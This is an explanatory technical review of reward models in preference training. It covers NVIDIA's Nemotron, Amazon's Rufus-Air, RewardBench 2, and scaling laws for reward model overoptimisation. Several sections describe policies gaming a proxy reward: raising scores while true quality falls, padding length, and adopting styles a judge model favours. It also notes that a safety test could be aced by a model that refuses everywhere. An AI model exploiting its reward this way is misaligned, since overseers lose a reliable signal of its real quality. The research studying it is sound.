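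NVIDIA then trained the same Llama model with three methods. DPO used the preference pairs directly, while PPO and REINFORCE used the reward model. The main test was Arena Hard, which consists of difficult questions from users. A judge model compares each answer with one from a fixed baseline model. AlpacaEval 2 works similarly and corrects for answer length.

| Model | Arena Hard | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Mean answer length, characters |
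|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, the starting model | 55.7 | 38.1 | 1,729 |
| Best DPO variant | 52.9 | 41.0 | 1,515 |
| PPO | 58.6 | 43.8 | 1,843 |
| REINFORCE | 85.0 | 57.6 | 2,200 |

With the same reward model and prompts, REINFORCE raised the Arena Hard score by 29 points and PPO raised it by 3. NVIDIA's researchers suspect that PPO's learned critic introduced bias and instability, which REINFORCE avoids by averaging the scores of other answers instead. They did not isolate the critic's effect, and PPO has many other settings that could explain the gap. Still, the result shows that a good reward model does not guarantee a good result from reinforcement learning. It also conflicts with the comparison in *Tulu 3*, where PPO was no better than DPO, so neither ranking of the methods looks general.

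The 85.0 should be discounted somewhat because GPT-4-Turbo judged all the tests, and NVIDIA's researchers acknowledge that it was probably weaker than some of the models it was ranking. Nemotron ranked first on Arena Hard. NVIDIA's *Llama 3.1 Nemotron 70B Instruct* reports that on 24 October 2024 the model ranked 9th on Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two answers, and 26th after a correction for style. People liked the model's answers, but a good part of the appeal seems to have come from presentation.

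### Rufus-Air: a third-party reward model in the last stage

Unlike NVIDIA, which built its own reward model, an Amazon team trained Rufus-Air with an existing one, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B. It supplied the only reward in the last of eight training stages. The policy was built on the open base model GLM-4.5-Air-Base and has 106 billion parameters, with 12 billion active for each token. It is about 13 times the size of the reward model and comes from a different model family.

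Chang and colleagues added the stage because answers had grown longer over the earlier stages without becoming more useful, and because none of those stages had checked the final answer for harmful or incoherent content. They chose reinforcement learning over DPO so that the reward would apply to the policy's own answers.

The stages run from the reward that is hardest for a policy to exploit to the one that is easiest. Mathematics and coding come first, with answers that a program can check, and the learned reward comes last. Instruction following is an exception. Its reward comes from a judge model, but it runs early because the policy could already do most of what the judge rewarded and had little room to game it. Chang and colleagues argue that running the riskiest stage last shortens the time the policy spends optimizing a reward it can game. Putting a stage last does not itself make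 it shorter, but it does mean that no later stage builds on any bad habits the policy learns from the reward model. It does not protect the earlier gains, since the last stage changes the same weights that hold them.

Choosing prompts was the hardest part, and three choices failed:

- The full HH-RLHF set, 112,052 entries, damaged other abilities, most visibly coding and instruction following.
- With HelpSteer3's more varied but hard-to-score tasks, the reward rose slowly while scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse.
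- Prompts with complex instructions or tool use were unsuitable because the reward model could not tell whether an answer met all the constraints.

The team settled on the 75,815 HH-RLHF prompts that remained after it removed entries with missing or degenerate answers. The reason this filter helped is not obvious, because training used only the prompts. Perhaps a prompt with a broken answer is often broken itself.

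The algorithm was GRPO, with a length penalty that lowers the score of an over-long answer only if the score is positive. Exempting negative scores makes sense if the penalty multiplies the score, because multiplying −4 by 0.8 gives −3.2, which would reward the extra length. But the zero point of a Bradley–Terry model is arbitrary, so the rule may penalise length on one prompt and not on another for reasons unrelated to quality. The rule would also work poorly with other reward models. NVIDIA's reward model gave the answers in RewardBench scores from −33.5 to 2.65, and the penalty would have no effect on most of that range.

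The team released the checkpoint from iteration 29. Its results on Arena-Hard v2, a newer version of the benchmark NVIDIA used, were better than before the stage:

| Test | Before the last stage | After | GLM-4.5-Air, the vendor's own instruct model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard v2, hard prompts | 83.1 | 89.1 | 55.0 |
| Arena-Hard v2, creative writing | 38.6 | 53.0 | 60.3 |

Scores on the run's own tests of instruction following and competition mathematics changed by at most 1.3 points. The creative writing score rose most but stayed below that of the vendor's model. Chang and colleagues note that they did not try a reward model tuned for style.

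These figures are good evidence that a released reward model can improve a much larger policy that it had no earlier part in training. It is hard to tell from them how much of the gain is due to this particular reward model, because the team tried no other and reports no run without the length penalty and no DPO run for comparison. The judge was also a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, so Rufus-Air may have learned a style in this stage that both Skywork's model and Claude score highly. Harmlessness was one of the stage's aims, but the published benchmarks do not include a safety test.

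During training, the team also tracked scores on Arena-Hard v2 prompts, which the policy did not train on. Skywork's reward model produced these scores too. They can show whether the policy's gains carry over to new prompts, but not whether the policy is exploiting the reward model, because exploitation would also raise them.

### Overoptimisation

When a model is trained against a reward model, the score can keep rising after the answers have stopped improving. This effect is called overoptimisation, and it is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Tracking the effect closely with human judges would take an enormous number of comparisons, so *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a large reward model in place of people.

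This "gold" model was InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model, and Gao and colleagues treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. They set aside a tenth of the pairs and used the rest to train smaller "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, by best-of-N or by PPO without a KL penalty, and scored the results with the gold model.

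The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose to a peak and then fell. Simple curves fit the gold score well as a function of d = √KL, the distance from the starting model. The first two rows below come from Gao and colleagues, and the rest follow from setting the slope, and then the score, to zero.

| | Best-of-N | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Gold score relative to the start | d(α − βd) | d(α − β log d) |
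| What the constants depend on | Size and data of the proxy | Size and data of the proxy |
| Distance d at the peak | α/(2β) | exp(α/β − 1) |
| Gold score at the peak | α²/(4β) | β · exp(α/β − 1) |
| Distance at which the whole gain is lost | 2 times the peak distance | 2.72 times the peak distance |

Here β is a fitted constant, not the strength of the KL penalty, and each method has its own α and β. Roughly, α measures how fast quality improves at first, and β measures how fast the proxy's errors reduce that improvement. With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.2 for best-of-N, the gain peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5, which corresponds to N of about 1,400. At d = 4 the gain has shrunk to 0.8, and at d = 5 the selected answers are no better than ordinary ones, although their proxy scores are higher than at any smaller d.

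Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N curve using values of N up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results for N up to 60,000. This is a stronger test than fitting a curve to existing data.

Random error in the proxy explains only part of the pattern. Suppose the proxy score is the sum of the gold score and independent noise, which are both normally distributed with the same variance. An answer that scores 2 points above average on the proxy is then, on average, 1 point above average on gold. Half of the apparent gain is noise, but the gold score keeps rising with more optimisation. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy gives longer answers higher scores, and the policy keeps adding length well past the point where it helps.

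Larger proxies gave a higher peak in gold score and a slower decline. More data helped too, although proxies of any size were barely better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Unexpectedly, a larger policy did not exploit the proxy more. A 6-billion-parameter policy started out better than the 1.2-billion one and so gained less, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance.

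The experiment measures the gap between a reward model and its labels, but not the gap between the labels and what people want, so the real problem is probably worse. It also used GPT-3 models, which Gao and colleagues considered too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately. They warned that the curves might not hold for systems that can, and today's policies are far more capable than those GPT-3 models.

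### What later work confirms and revises

Overoptimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested DPO and related methods, using GPT-4's preferences in place of a gold score. The curve used for reinforcement learning fitted these results too, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. Overoptimisation can also occur with verifiable rewards. In *Tulu 3*, policies that moved further from the starting model while training on mathematics usually had lower average scores on other tests. The program's checks were accurate, but they measured only one of the things the researchers cared about.

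Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the effect of the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model, each possible answer has an independent, normally distributed quality with standard deviation σ. A policy with a KL budget of K, guided by M comparisons, can improve average quality by at most

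σ √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

where p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. If K is smaller, the policy has not moved far enough to use what the comparisons could teach it. If the logarithm is smaller, moving further brings no gain and risks overoptimisation. The KL budget should therefore grow with the logarithm of the data, and ten times as many comparisons justify about 2.3 nats more.

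Aouad and colleagues used a released NVIDIA reward model with 70 billion parameters as the gold model. They built proxies on Qwen3 base models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters and trained them on M comparisons, with M ranging from 600 to 300,000. For each proxy they found the highest gold score that best-of-N could reach with N up to 8,192. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in this score, compared with 80.3 per cent for √M and 57.1 per cent for M. The pattern held when they added noise that flipped a third of the labels.

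The exact form is less certain than these figures suggest. For the smallest proxy, a curve in log M fitted about as well as one in √(log M), and very slightly better with noisy labels. Returns diminish steeply under either form. When the number of comparisons rises 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, √(log M) grows by only 40 per cent.

The theory also assumes that comparisons give no information about answers outside the dataset, whereas a real reward model is useful because it generalises. Aouad and colleagues used best-of-N and a reweighting of sampled answers that imitates ideal reinforcement learning, and left human preferences and policy training to future work. The rule is a reasonable guide to how the KL budget should scale with data, but it does not give developers a specific value for a particular released reward model.

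### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to stop early. Ai2's researchers tested their Tülu 3 policies every 40 to 100 steps and kept the best checkpoint rather than the last. This works only if the test is independent of the reward model. A developer who uses a released reward model has no gold score, and so needs either fresh human comparisons or a judge unlikely to make the same mistakes as the reward model.

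The KL penalty is the standard safeguard, but the evidence that it does more than early stopping is weak. When Gao and colleagues varied its strength, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point. A stronger penalty made the policy settle sooner. It also raised the proxy score at a given distance, which widened the gap between apparent and real quality. They caution that this result may depend heavily on their training settings.

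Length penalties address one known symptom of overoptimisation. For DPO-type methods, the 2024 study of direct alignment algorithms found that correcting for length changed the trade-off between KL divergence and quality but did not prevent overoptimisation, and may have made it worse. Rufus-Air's length penalty may well have kept answers short, but it would not have stopped the policy from exploiting other weaknesses in the reward model.

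Retraining the reward model on the policy's new answers addresses the cause more directly, because those answers are no longer unfamiliar to it. If a run covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, Gao and colleagues calculate that the final gold score rises by

β · d · log k

with β from the reinforcement learning curve. Four rounds instead of one would add about 1.39βd. The calculation assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that distances add up, and Gao and colleagues did not test it with repeated training. It also needs new labels each time. Someone who downloads a reward model gets it frozen, and can follow this route only by collecting comparisons and continuing its training.

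Ensembles need no new labels. The developer scores each answer with several reward models and combines the scores cautiously, for example by taking the lowest, so that a bad answer earns a high reward only if every model overrates it. Aouad and colleagues cite several studies in which ensembles and similar pessimistic adjustments reduced overoptimisation. One of these, by Eisenstein and others in 2023, found that ensembles did not eliminate it. Public reward models make an ensemble easy to assemble, but many of them share a lineage, which weakens the protection.

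## Whether a reward model works for a model it was not built for

A reward model transfers to a new policy if using it improves that policy's answers about as much as using a reward model built for the policy would. Many people who download one would accept any real improvement, because their alternative is to have no reward model. By either standard, the improvement has to appear on a measure other than the reward model's own score, because reinforcement learning can raise that score without making the answers better.

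### Tokenizer, lineage and prompts

A tokenizer mismatch between the reward model and the policy is mostly an engineering problem. The training program has to turn each finished answer back into text, then apply the reward model's own chat template and tokenizer. This is enough to get one score for a whole answer, but not for PPO with a critic copied from the reward model, because the critic must output a value at each of the policy's own tokens.

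A difference in starting model between the reward model and the policy is harder to correct for. A scalar reward model computes its score from the features of the language model it started from, so it inherits much of that model's strengths and weaknesses in representing text. Two reward models trained on the same pairs but built from different starting models can rank answers the same way on most benchmark questions and still rank a particular policy's answers differently.

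A reward model may be unreliable on unfamiliar prompts even when it shares a tokenizer and lineage with the policy. One trained on general conversation has little basis for scoring proofs or tool calls, so a policy trained on prompts that require them learns from scores of unknown accuracy.

### How researchers test reward models

The first widely used benchmark, RewardBench, came out in March 2024. Lambert and colleagues gave each reward model a prompt with a chosen and a rejected answer, and counted a win if the chosen answer scored higher. Three of the first five leaders were DPO-trained language models rather than standalone reward models. By October 2024, NVIDIA's best reward model had reached 94.1 per cent, which left little room to tell good models apart.

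*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), built at Ai2, is a harder successor to RewardBench. It has 1,865 prompts, about 70 per cent of them unpublished questions from real users. Most prompts have one right answer and three wrong ones, so guessing scores 25 per cent. Leading models score about 20 points lower than on the original. Part of the drop comes from the format, because a model that ranks 90 per cent of pairs correctly would pick the best of four answers only 73 per cent of the time (0.9³) if its errors were independent.

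| Domain | Prompts | What sets the right answer apart | Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 3.1 8B | Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 8B | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | It has no factual errors | 84.6 | 79.9 | 67.4 |
| Precise instructions | 160 | It obeys a checkable constraint, such as avoiding the letter u | 66.3 | 50.0 | 57.5 |
| Mathematics | 183 | It reaches the correct result | 77.6 | 77.0 | 85.2 |
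| Safety | 450 | It declines a harmful request | 96.7 | 94.0 | 90.9 |
| Focus | 495 | It answers the question asked | 98.4 | 96.4 | 84.1 |
| Ties | 102 | It is one of several equally good answers | 81.2 | 72.9 | 80.9 |
| Average | | | 84.1 | 78.4 | 77.7 |

In the Ties domain, a prompt such as "Name a color of the rainbow" has many right answers. To do well, a reward model must score every right answer above every wrong one, with a gap larger than the spread among the right ones. The final score weights the six domains equally, so one Ties prompt counts almost five times as much as one Focus prompt. A weakness of the Safety domain is that a reward model that preferred refusals everywhere would do well on it.

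When Ai2 released RewardBench 2 in June 2025, the top scorers included Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general language model prompted as a judge, and models built on Gemma 2 27B and Llama, according to The Letter Two's *Ai2's RewardBench 2 Is a Tougher Benchmark* (2025). Skywork's Llama-based model then raised the best score by more than six points and was still near the top a year later. *Skill-RM* (2026) reports a score of 84.1 for it, compared with 82.3 for a rubric-based judge built on Qwen3-32B.

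The average does not show how much scores differ between domains. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) describes a judge with learned rubrics that scored 81.9 on precise instructions and 72.4 on safety, compared with 64.1 and 96.7 for Skywork's model. Users can check the domain scores for kinds of prompts that a model may not suit. Skywork's Qwen3-based model picks the right answer to only half of the precise-instruction prompts, and the Rufus-Air team found that the same model could not reliably score prompts with complex constraints.

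### Two experiments with opposite results

Malik and colleagues tested whether the benchmark predicts how useful a reward model is, first in best-of-N sampling and then in PPO.

For best-of-N, Malik and colleagues generated 16 answers to each prompt with Tülu 3 8B SFT, the version of Tülu 3 that had only been through supervised fine-tuning. They used each of 113 reward models to select the highest-scoring answers, then measured how good these were on seven tasks, including mathematics, coding and factual questions. The correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and the quality of the answers it selected was 0.87. It would probably be lower for a stronger generator, because when they tried several, too many of the 16 answers were already correct for the choice of reward model to matter much.

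In the PPO experiments, the same Tülu model was trained against each of 17 reward models, using prompts from Tülu 3's preference data. The table groups the reward models by starting model and training data. The last two columns average different sets of tasks, so scores should be compared only within a column.

| Reward models | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine built on Tülu 3 8B, with Tülu preference data | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
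| Three built on Tülu 3 8B, with deliberately reversed preferences | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Two built on Tülu 3 8B, with Skywork preference data only | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Three built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, with Tülu preference data | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

The policy's score started at 54.1. All nine matched reward models raised it by 5.4 to 6.6 points, even though their benchmark scores differed by 19 points. The Llama-based reward models, which were not matched to the policy, had the highest benchmark scores and the best results in best-of-16, but they raised the policy's score by only 0.4 to 2.3 points.

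One pair of runs isolates the effect of the starting model. Both reward models were trained on the combined Tülu and Skywork data for one epoch at the same learning rate. The one built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored higher on the benchmark than the one built on Tülu 3 8B SFT (72.9 against 67.9), but the policy trained with it scored lower (54.5 against 60.4).

Tülu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct both descend from the Llama 3.1 8B base model and have the same tokenizer. Malik and colleagues left out other tokenizers because they complicate PPO. A difference in later training alone was therefore enough to lose most of the benefit. The Letter Two describes this as a warning about reward models from a different model family, but the experiment did not test any, so the result does not show whether a less closely related model would do worse.

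It is also unclear why the mismatch reduced performance so much. If the PPO program initialised its critic from the reward model, the mismatch affected both the reward and the critic, and a poor critic could explain part of the drop in performance. The scale of the scores may also have contributed, because a reward model with more widely spread scores needs a stronger KL penalty. Malik and colleagues tried a second value of β for the mismatched models, but the two values, 0.0325 and 0.05, were close together.

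The reward models trained only on Skywork data lost less, about two points on average. Malik and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the prompts used to train the reward models and those used in PPO. However, the Tülu data also contain answers written by Tülu 3 8B SFT, so the matched reward models were trained on this policy's answers as well as on similar prompts.

*Chasing the Tail* (2025) suggests that training a reward model on the policy's own writing helps in itself. It trained a Qwen3-8B policy against reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The policy's win rate was 26.8 per cent when the reward model was trained on pairs of the policy's own answers, and 22.4 per cent when it was trained on pairs of much better answers by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Combining both sources raised the win rate to 30.7 per cent but did not improve the score on HealthBench, a test of answers to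 medical questions. GPT-4.1 both labelled the pairs and judged the wins, so the extra wins may reflect a style that GPT-4.1 rates highly.

### Better reward models with little to show for it

*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) had already reported a plateau like the one among Malik and colleagues' nine matched reward models. Ivison, Wang and colleagues trained Tülu 2 13B against four reward models of the same lineage, which differed in size and in which of two datasets they were trained on. The smaller dataset was UltraFeedback, and the larger one combined it with five others.

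| Reward model | RewardBench | Best-of-16 average | Average after PPO | GSM8K after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 56.9 | 62.2 | 53.0 |
| 13B, mixed data | 79.8 | 58.3 | 61.6 | 51.0 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 73.6 | 61.1 | 62.8 | 58.0 |
| 70B, mixed data | 73.9 | 60.6 | 61.8 | 51.5 |

The policy averaged 56.8 before PPO, and every reward model raised that average by nearly the same amount. The reward model with the best RewardBench score produced the weakest policy, although the differences are small. Only the 70-billion-parameter model trained on UltraFeedback stood out, mainly on the school mathematics problems in GSM8K.

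Ivison and colleagues also changed the prompts. When they trained the policy on GSM8K's training problems with the 70-billion-parameter reward models, its best GSM8K score rose from 46 to 62 per cent. The 13-billion-parameter reward model trained on UltraFeedback did worse on any prompts other than UltraFeedback's. Prompts that a weaker reward model cannot score can thus still be useful for training with a stronger one.

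Even a large reward model did not always improve the policy. In a later run with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 policy, a 70-billion-parameter reward model trained on UltraFeedback raised the average score from 61.3 to 65.8. With mathematics and coding prompts added, the average fell to 58.9, below the policy's starting score, and the reasoning score dropped from 60.8 to 40.6. The same change of prompts lowered Tülu 2 13B's score by only 0.4 points. The Llama 3 drop came from a single run and may have had other causes, but it is a reason not to assume that more varied prompts are harmless.

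### Reward variance

Accuracy depends only on the order in which a reward model ranks answers. Reinforcement learning also uses the distances between scores, and only for answers that the policy actually writes. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measure these distances with the reward variance, which for a prompt x is

Var = ½ · E[ ( r(x, y) − r(x, y′) )² ]

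where y and y′ are two answers sampled independently from the policy. It is low when the reward model gives the policy's likely answers nearly the same score.

Suppose a policy gives three answers to a prompt, each a third of the time. Their true qualities are 1, 0 and −1. Two reward models each have scores ranging from −1 to 1 over all possible answers.

| | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C | Pairs ranked correctly | Reward variance | Initial rise in true quality |
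|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True quality | 1 | 0 | −1 | | | |
| Accurate reward model | 0.1 | 0 | −0.1 | 3 of 3 | 0.0067 | 0.022 |
| Flawed reward model | 1 | −1 | 0 | 2 of 3 | 0.67 | 0.111 |

The last column assumes the simplest kind of policy, with one adjustable number per answer. For a small update, true quality then rises in proportion to

Σ π(y)² · ( r(y) − r̄ ) · ( q(y) − q̄ )

where q is the true quality and r̄ and q̄ are the policy's averages. The flawed model puts B and C in the wrong order but still improves the policy five times as fast, because it clearly separates A from the rest.

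The accurate model gives this policy's answers similar scores because most of its range covers answers that the policy hardly ever writes, such as brilliant ones and gibberish. If another policy's answers scored 0.9, 0 and −0.9, the reward variance would be 81 times as high. The same reward model can therefore train one policy quickly and another very slowly.

Razin and colleagues proved that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the reward variance to the power −1/3. If the variance falls by a factor of 100, this minimum time grows by a factor of about 4.6. Best-of-N is unaffected by low variance because it uses only the order of the scores, and a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for it. Low variance could therefore explain why the Llama-based reward models in *RewardBench 2* did well in best-of-16 and badly in PPO, but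 Malik and colleagues do not report the reward variances needed to check this.

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained a small language model, Pythia-2.8B, and treated the scores of a public reward model, ArmoRM, as the truth. One of their reward models ranked every pair as ArmoRM did but gave scores that were closer together. It improved the policy much more slowly than reward models that ranked only 59 to 66 per cent of the policy's answer pairs correctly.

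They also trained Pythia and Llama 3.2 policies against four public reward models built by others, including two based on Google's Gemma. The best reward model depended on the policy. Training against RM-Gemma-2B, the reward model with the highest variance, increased its score the most for every policy, but true quality did not improve correspondingly because the reward model was inaccurate. High variance speeds up learning of whatever the reward model scores highly, whether or not those scores are accurate.

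GRPO's division by the standard deviation would remove the accurate model's disadvantage in the three-answer example, but it also magnifies noise when scores are close together. Chang and colleagues met this problem in an earlier stage of Rufus-Air's training, where a language model graded the results of web searches. The policy scored 55.8 to 64.8 on held-out questions over the run without the division, and 49.7 to 58.7 over the run with it.

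Which of a reward model's mistakes matter also depends on the policy. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, proved for a simplified policy that wrongly scoring an answer has almost no effect if the policy rarely gives that answer. The guarantee weakens rapidly during training, which fits the evidence on overoptimisation, where a policy moves towards answers it rarely gave before.

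Some reward model errors help training. If a policy often writes mediocre answers and rarely writes excellent ones, accurate scores can keep it writing mediocre ones for a long time, whereas scoring those too low pushes it towards better ones. A reward model's error rate on a benchmark counts these helpful errors the same as harmful ones.

### Copying the recipe

Malik and colleagues conclude that developers who want to run PPO should "take the recipe" of the reward model at the top of the leaderboard and train their own, rather than simply download it. This means starting from their own supervised fine-tuned model and using that reward model's preference data and training settings.

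The matched pair of runs supports this advice. With the same data and settings, starting from Tülu produced a reward model that scored five points lower on the benchmark, but the policy trained with it scored almost six points higher. The evidence is narrow, covering three mismatched reward models, one policy and one reinforcement learning algorithm. There is no comparable reason to retrain for best-of-N or data filtering. Nathan Lambert, one of the researchers behind the benchmark, told VentureBeat in *Your AI models are failing in production* that the benchmark can be used to choose a reward model for those purposes.

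Malik and colleagues scored eight models' answers to 977 prompts and found that reward models rank answers by the model they were trained from slightly higher than other reward models do. A Llama-based reward model that picks training examples from several language models' answers may therefore favour those by Llama models.

Skywork appears never to have released the data used to train its best reward models, so outsiders cannot repeat the leading model's training from their own checkpoint. They would have to use older and smaller public datasets.

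A developer can work around this by sampling pairs of answers from their own policy, labelling them with the downloaded reward model, and training a new reward model on those labels, starting from their own fine-tuned model. Razin and colleagues did this with ArmoRM and Pythia. After the researchers put all scores on the same scale, ArmoRM had a reward variance of 0.256 on Pythia's answers, while a Pythia-based reward model trained on ArmoRM's labels for Pythia's answers had a variance of 0.630.

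In the first couple of epochs, training against a copy of this kind raised ArmoRM's score faster than training against ArmoRM directly. The copy ranked only 66 per cent of the policy's pairs the same way as ArmoRM, and with longer training against such copies, the score levelled off and sometimes fell. The method therefore suits short runs. It also passes on ArmoRM's mistakes, and since ArmoRM supplied both the labels and the final scores, the experiment does not show that people would prefer the results.

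### Why Rufus-Air succeeded

Rufus-Air's results seem to contradict the warning about lineage. Its GLM policy and Qwen3-based reward model differed in tokenizer and lineage, yet its Arena-Hard v2 scores rose considerably. NVIDIA also used a reward model from a different lineage, built on Qwen3, to train Nemotron 3 Nano.

Much of the conflict comes from the choice of test. Malik and colleagues averaged nine tasks, and their mismatched reward models raised that average by up to 2.3 points. Arena-Hard tests open-ended answers, where a general chat reward model would probably help most. Rufus-Air's scores on instruction following and mathematics barely changed. The two results are compatible if a mismatched reward model can improve the style and presentation of answers while doing little for other skills.

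They also meet different standards for showing transfer. Chang and colleagues showed that Skywork's reward model helped, but they did not train a GLM-based one for comparison, which might have helped more.

Several other differences may have worked in Rufus-Air's favour:

- GRPO has no critic, so an ill-fitting reward model could not have given the policy a bad one.
- Skywork's model learned from 26 million pairs, written by many language models, compared with about 350,000 pairs at most for the reward models in Malik and colleagues' experiment. It is more likely to have seen answers like Rufus-Air's.
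- Chang and colleagues tried three sets of prompts that failed before settling on one that worked. Malik and colleagues kept their prompts fixed.
- The released checkpoint came from iteration 29, early enough that the policy may not have moved far from answers the reward model could judge.

No experiment described here distinguishes between these explanations. In 2026, Shang and colleagues trained policies from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families, but they were comparing ways of evaluating reward models, not measuring how much a mismatch reduces performance. A direct test would use one recipe to build reward models from starting models in several families, then train several policies against each reward model with both PPO and GRPO.

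A developer can check a downloaded reward model on their own policy before starting a long training run. Sampling about ten answers to each of a few hundred prompts is enough to estimate the reward variance, and people or an independent judge can label some pairs of those answers to estimate accuracy. In Razin and colleagues' Pythia experiment, an average of variance and accuracy correlated at 0.94 with the improvement in true quality after one epoch, compared with 0.83 for variance alone and −0.40 for accuracy alone. These figures come from only six reward models, and accuracy looks so bad largely because one of the six is the artificial model with squeezed scores.

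Shang and colleagues' newer measures give more weight to harmful errors. They usually predict the outcome of training better than plain accuracy does, but the correlation is sometimes still weak. A short trial run, scored by something other than the reward model, is more reliable than any of these measures.

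## What a released reward model lets others reproduce

Researchers could settle the disagreement about lineage by repeating each other's training runs and changing one part at a time. Whether they can depends on what the original team published and what the researchers want to reproduce. Reproducing a reported gain requires different files from finding out why the finished assistant writes long answers.

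### Four aims and the files they need

People use the word "reproduction" for at least four aims:

- *Rerunning* means repeating the same policy training with the same reward model, to see whether the result appears again.
- *Rebuilding* means training the reward model again from its preference pairs, to see whether the same data lead to the same scorer.
- *Substitution* means repeating the policy training with a different reward model, to see whether a finding depends on the original one.
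- *Tracing* means following a behaviour of the finished instruct model back to its reward.

| Published part | Rerunning | Rebuilding | Substitution | Tracing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model's weights, tokenizer and template | Needed | To check the copy | For comparison | Needed |
| Preference pairs and labelling rules | – | Needed | – | To get from the scores to the labels |
| Reward model's own starting checkpoint | – | Needed | – | – |
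| Code and settings for reward model training | – | Needed | – | – |
| Policy's starting checkpoint | Needed | – | Needed | Needed |
| Training prompts | Needed | – | Needed | To confirm the cause |
| Code and settings for policy training | Needed | – | Needed | To confirm the cause |
| Finished policy | To check the result | – | For comparison | Needed |

Others can rerun policy training with a frozen reward model even if its preference pairs are private, because that training uses only the reward model's scores.

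Tracing a model's habit to the reward model takes the most work. A researcher can compare the policies from just before and just after reinforcement learning to see whether the habit appeared in that stage. They can also score pairs of answers that differ only in the habit, to see whether the reward model scores answers with the habit higher. Even if both are true, the reward model may not have caused the habit, so the convincing test is to change the reward, train again and see whether the habit disappears.

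### How far particular releases go

Ai2 published the checkpoints and training code for OLMo 2, so an outsider can load the DPO checkpoint, initialize the critic from the reward model, and repeat the last stage of training without repeating the earlier ones. Rebuilding the reward model requires some investigation, because Ai2's model card does not specify which preference pairs it was trained on. The reward model is nearly useless for tracing where the finished model's habits came from. Its scores were never part of OLMo 2's reward, so a habit must come from the DPO pairs, the checking programs or an earlier stage.

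One stage of Rufus-Air's training uses a reward model from another group, Skywork. Chang and colleagues chose it partly because it is public, which keeps the stage reproducible. The prompts and the base model are also public. However, the stage starts from a checkpoint that seven earlier stages produced, and anyone without that checkpoint has to repeat them. Supervised fine-tuning alone took about 13 days on 64 machines with eight H200 processors each. The team also used its own adaptation of the public training program Slime, and an internal search engine for one of the stages.

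A successful rerun would not match Rufus-Air's published figures exactly. Chang and colleagues list two scores, 71.1 and 73.4, for the same intermediate checkpoint on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. A two-point difference on this test would therefore not be evidence that a rerun had failed.

Skywork appears never to have released its preference pairs, so outsiders cannot rebuild the reward model used to train Rufus-Air. They can trace one of Rufus-Air's behaviors to the reward model's scores, but not to the labels behind those scores.

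### When the judge is withdrawn

A commercial model accessed over the internet is the least durable kind of scorer. Many papers on preference training used OpenAI's gpt-4-1106-preview to judge answers in Arena-Hard. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* still relied on it in February 2026. The paper acknowledges in its reproducibility statement that a third party controls access, but argues that others can adapt the evaluation to a different judge.

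*LSC-DPO* (October 2026) used gpt-4.1 as the judge because OpenAI had retired the earlier one. It evaluated published checkpoints from a study of SimPO, a relative of DPO, on both the original Arena-Hard and the newer version.

| Llama 3 8B after | Arena-Hard v0.1 | Arena-Hard v2.0, hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 26.4 | 9.2 |
| Further training with CPO | 22.4 | 7.4 |
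| Further training with SimPO | 20.1 | 1.8 |
| Further training with DPO | 16.3 | 2.3 |
| Further training with KTO | 10.3 | 0.7 |

All eight preference methods, four of which are in the table, scored below the model without preference training. On two other benchmarks the same methods appeared to help, and their ranking also differed from earlier Arena-Hard reports. The new judge may be stricter about something these methods damage, or the old one may have rewarded something superficial. Nobody can now run both judges to find out. The researchers left Arena-Hard out of their main results.

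The retired judge was a dated version, which OpenAI does not silently update. Using a dated version protects a study from changes to the judge, but not from its withdrawal. Here the judge only graded finished models. If a team had used it as the reward during training, no one could have rerun that training after OpenAI withdrew the judge.

### Rebuilding OpenAI's summarisation work

The best-documented reproduction of RLHF is described in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*. Shengyi Huang and colleagues at Hugging Face, Mila and Fuxi AI Lab repeated the whole process that Stiennon and colleagues had used to summarize Reddit posts, using the comparisons that the earlier team had published. For each of three sizes of Pythia language model, they fine-tuned on 116,722 human-written summaries, trained a reward model on 92,858 comparisons, and ran PPO for a million sampled summaries.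 They used four random seeds and a single learning rate throughout.

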